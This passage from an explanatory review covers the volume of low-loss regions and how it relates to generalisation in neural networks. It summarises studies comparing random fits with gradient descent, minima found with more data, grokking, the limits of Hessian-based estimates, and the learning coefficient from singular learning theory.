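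|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. It shrank for most combinations of three architectures and two data sets, but with the deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600.

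How well the table supports the conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage of gradient descent. With 30 examples, the error rate of a random fit was 1.7 times that of gradient descent. The ratio rose to 2.0 with 300 examples and 2.2 with 600, so by this measure the advantage grew. On FashionMNIST, the ratio for the base network fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so both measures agree with the conclusion on that dataset.

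The number of examples also can't fully explain the earlier disagreement. Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images in their MNIST experiment, but Pakman and colleagues still found a large difference with 300. Yang's network had just 362 weights, or about 1.4 per image, while Pakman's base network had more than 250 per image when trained on 300 images. The number of weights per example may therefore matter more than the number of examples, though the comparison is rough because one study used continuous weights and the other used binary weights.

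Pakman and colleagues also found that random fits were consistently more accurate in the wider network, and that depth had mixed effects. No general rule about network size has held up across these studies. Greater width has sometimes improved the typical exact fit, sometimes worsened it and sometimes made no difference, and the same is true of greater depth.

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume does not fundamentally explain generalisation, because whether a region generalises well depends on the true labels as well as on the network. They see large good regions as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

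### Minima reached with more data

Poisoning adds wrongly labelled examples to produce minima that are worse than the usual ones. Fan and colleagues instead added correctly labelled examples, which produced better minima. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a good minimum of the loss on those 60 images. They could then compare the loss on those 60 images around this network with the same loss around a network trained only on the 60.

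In their standard network, training on 60 images gave 67.5% test accuracy, and training on the full training set gave 97.7%. But the better network had much less volume around it in the loss on the 60 images. Random steps away from the 60-image minimum could go further before that loss reached the cutoff than any of the steps from the full-data minimum. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and SVHN. In a linear model, the loss would have had the same shape around both minima. In these networks, the best minima of the small-data loss were sharp and occupied little volume, and training on the small set never found them.

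These results support the volume hypothesis in part, since training does seem to end in minima that fill a large volume of parameter space. But they undermine the claim that such minima are good, because the largest ones can be mediocre. Peleg and Hein had seen something similar with their narrowest LeNet. It could represent much better solutions than the ones SGD found from a few images, and it reached those better solutions when trained on 400.

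On this account, more data helps because it changes which minima are large. Adding examples shrinks nearly all the regions and eliminates those that fit the old examples but not the new ones. In the standard MNIST network, the largest distance one could move from the minimum that training found scaled as D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training examples. A thousand times as much data made this distance only about 3.6 times smaller, but the volume depends on the distance raised to the power of the number of weights.

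Fan and colleagues do not recommend looking for sharp minima. Adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the volume of the minima more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, which suggests that most sharp minima are bad and only a few are excellent. For a fixed training set, SAM and small batches led to minima with larger volume and somewhat better test accuracy. So the relation between volume and generalisation depends on whether one varies the optimiser or the data.

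In two tasks, spiral classification and modular arithmetic (adding numbers that wrap round, as on a clock), training on a given data set sometimes ended at minima with less volume than those reached with more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that very many small minima of the same quality might together fill a lot of space. This is possible, which means measurements around single minima cannot refute the hypothesis.

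The distinction between local and total volume matters for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. Fan and colleagues trained a network on modular arithmetic for ten times longer than it took to fit the data. The volume around the weights shrank steadily while test accuracy rose sharply. But *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an especially strong high-entropy advantage in grokking, meaning that generalising solutions fill more of the space. Both results can be true if there are very many generalising solutions, each with little volume around it.

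### What the Hessian misses

Many estimates of volume, including the one Wu, Zhu and E used to support their claim about basins, rely on the Hessian's eigenvalues and fail when an eigenvalue is zero.

Compare the losses w² and w⁴, both with a minimum at w = 0. The second derivative there is 2 for w² and 0 for w⁴. Going by the Hessian alone, the loss w⁴ would never rise, and the low-loss region would be infinitely wide. In fact, the loss stays below a cutoff c on an interval of length

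2c^(1/2) for w² and 2c^(1/4) for w⁴.

At a cutoff of one in a hundred million, these lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02, so the second is 100 times larger but not infinite. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to singular learning theory, criticises this because the directions with zero eigenvalues are often the most informative. The remedy also gives the wrong rate, since the estimated width then always shrinks like c^(1/2).

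Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses the rate at which the low-loss region around a minimum shrinks as the loss limit is lowered. Let V(c) be the volume of the region near a minimum where the loss is at most c above its lowest value. As c shrinks, V(c) behaves like c^λ, apart from possible logarithmic factors, and the exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. For a single weight w, λ is ½ if the loss is w² and ¼ if it is w⁴. If all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, each of the N weights contributes ½, so λ is N/2. A direction in which the loss stays constant contributes nothing. Twice λ is therefore a kind of effective number of parameters, and a smaller λ means that more of the nearby parameter space has low loss.

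In a linear model with squared loss and n linearly independent training inputs, the loss is quadratic along the n directions the inputs span and constant along the null space. The learning coefficient is therefore n/2 at every exact fit, good or bad. In the two-weight example, it is ½.

In a network the coefficient can vary. It doesn't in the diagonal version of the example, where it is also ½ at every exact fit, because the slope of the prediction is never zero when the label is 2. But change the label of the example (1, 2) to 0, and write each weight as a cube, βᵢ = uᵢ³. The loss becomes

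(u₁³ + 2u₂³)².

Its minima form a straight line through the origin. At every minimum except the origin, the prediction has a non-zero slope in some direction, so λ is ½. At the origin, doubling u multiplies the loss by 2⁶ and the area of a region by 2², so the low-loss area shrinks like c^(2/6) and λ is ⅓. With a cutoff of c = 10⁻¹², c^(1/3) is 100 times larger than c^(1/2). The origin represents β = (0, 0), which ignores both features, while the other minima represent β = (2t, −t) for non-zero t. The extra low-loss area therefore belongs to the simplest function, which is right if neither feature matters but wrong if the true weights are (2, −1).

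Larger networks have more ways to produce such differences. If the output weight of a hidden unit is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the function. The fewer units a function needs, the more weights can vary in this way. This is one reason to expect random weights to produce simple functions more often than complex ones.

The theory connects this exponent to generalisation through Bayesian inference, which considers all weights at once and gives more influence to those that fit the data better. With n examples, the total influence of a region with average loss L and coefficient λ is roughly proportional to

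e^(−nL) n^(−λ).

If two regions have equal loss but their coefficients differ by 10, the region with the smaller coefficient has 10⁶⁰ times the influence when there are a million examples. The expected test loss of the Bayesian prediction exceeds the best possible by about λ/n, so a smaller coefficient also means better generalisation.

These formulas describe what happens as the number of examples grows while the model stays the same. L is the loss on all possible data, not only on the training examples. A model with more weights than examples may be far from that limit. Two of its exact fits can have the same training loss but very different values of L, and then λ alone does not show which is better. Another doubt, the biggest according to the introduction, is that SGD does not perform Bayesian inference, so it need not favour the same regions.

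The exponent also depends on what one measures. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff in their volume estimates for Pythia, the exponent came out close to N/2, as if the network had no flat directions. Published estimates based on the training loss are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their KL divergence responds to changes in behaviour that the loss does not reflect, or that their normal distribution limits how much the flat directions can contribute.
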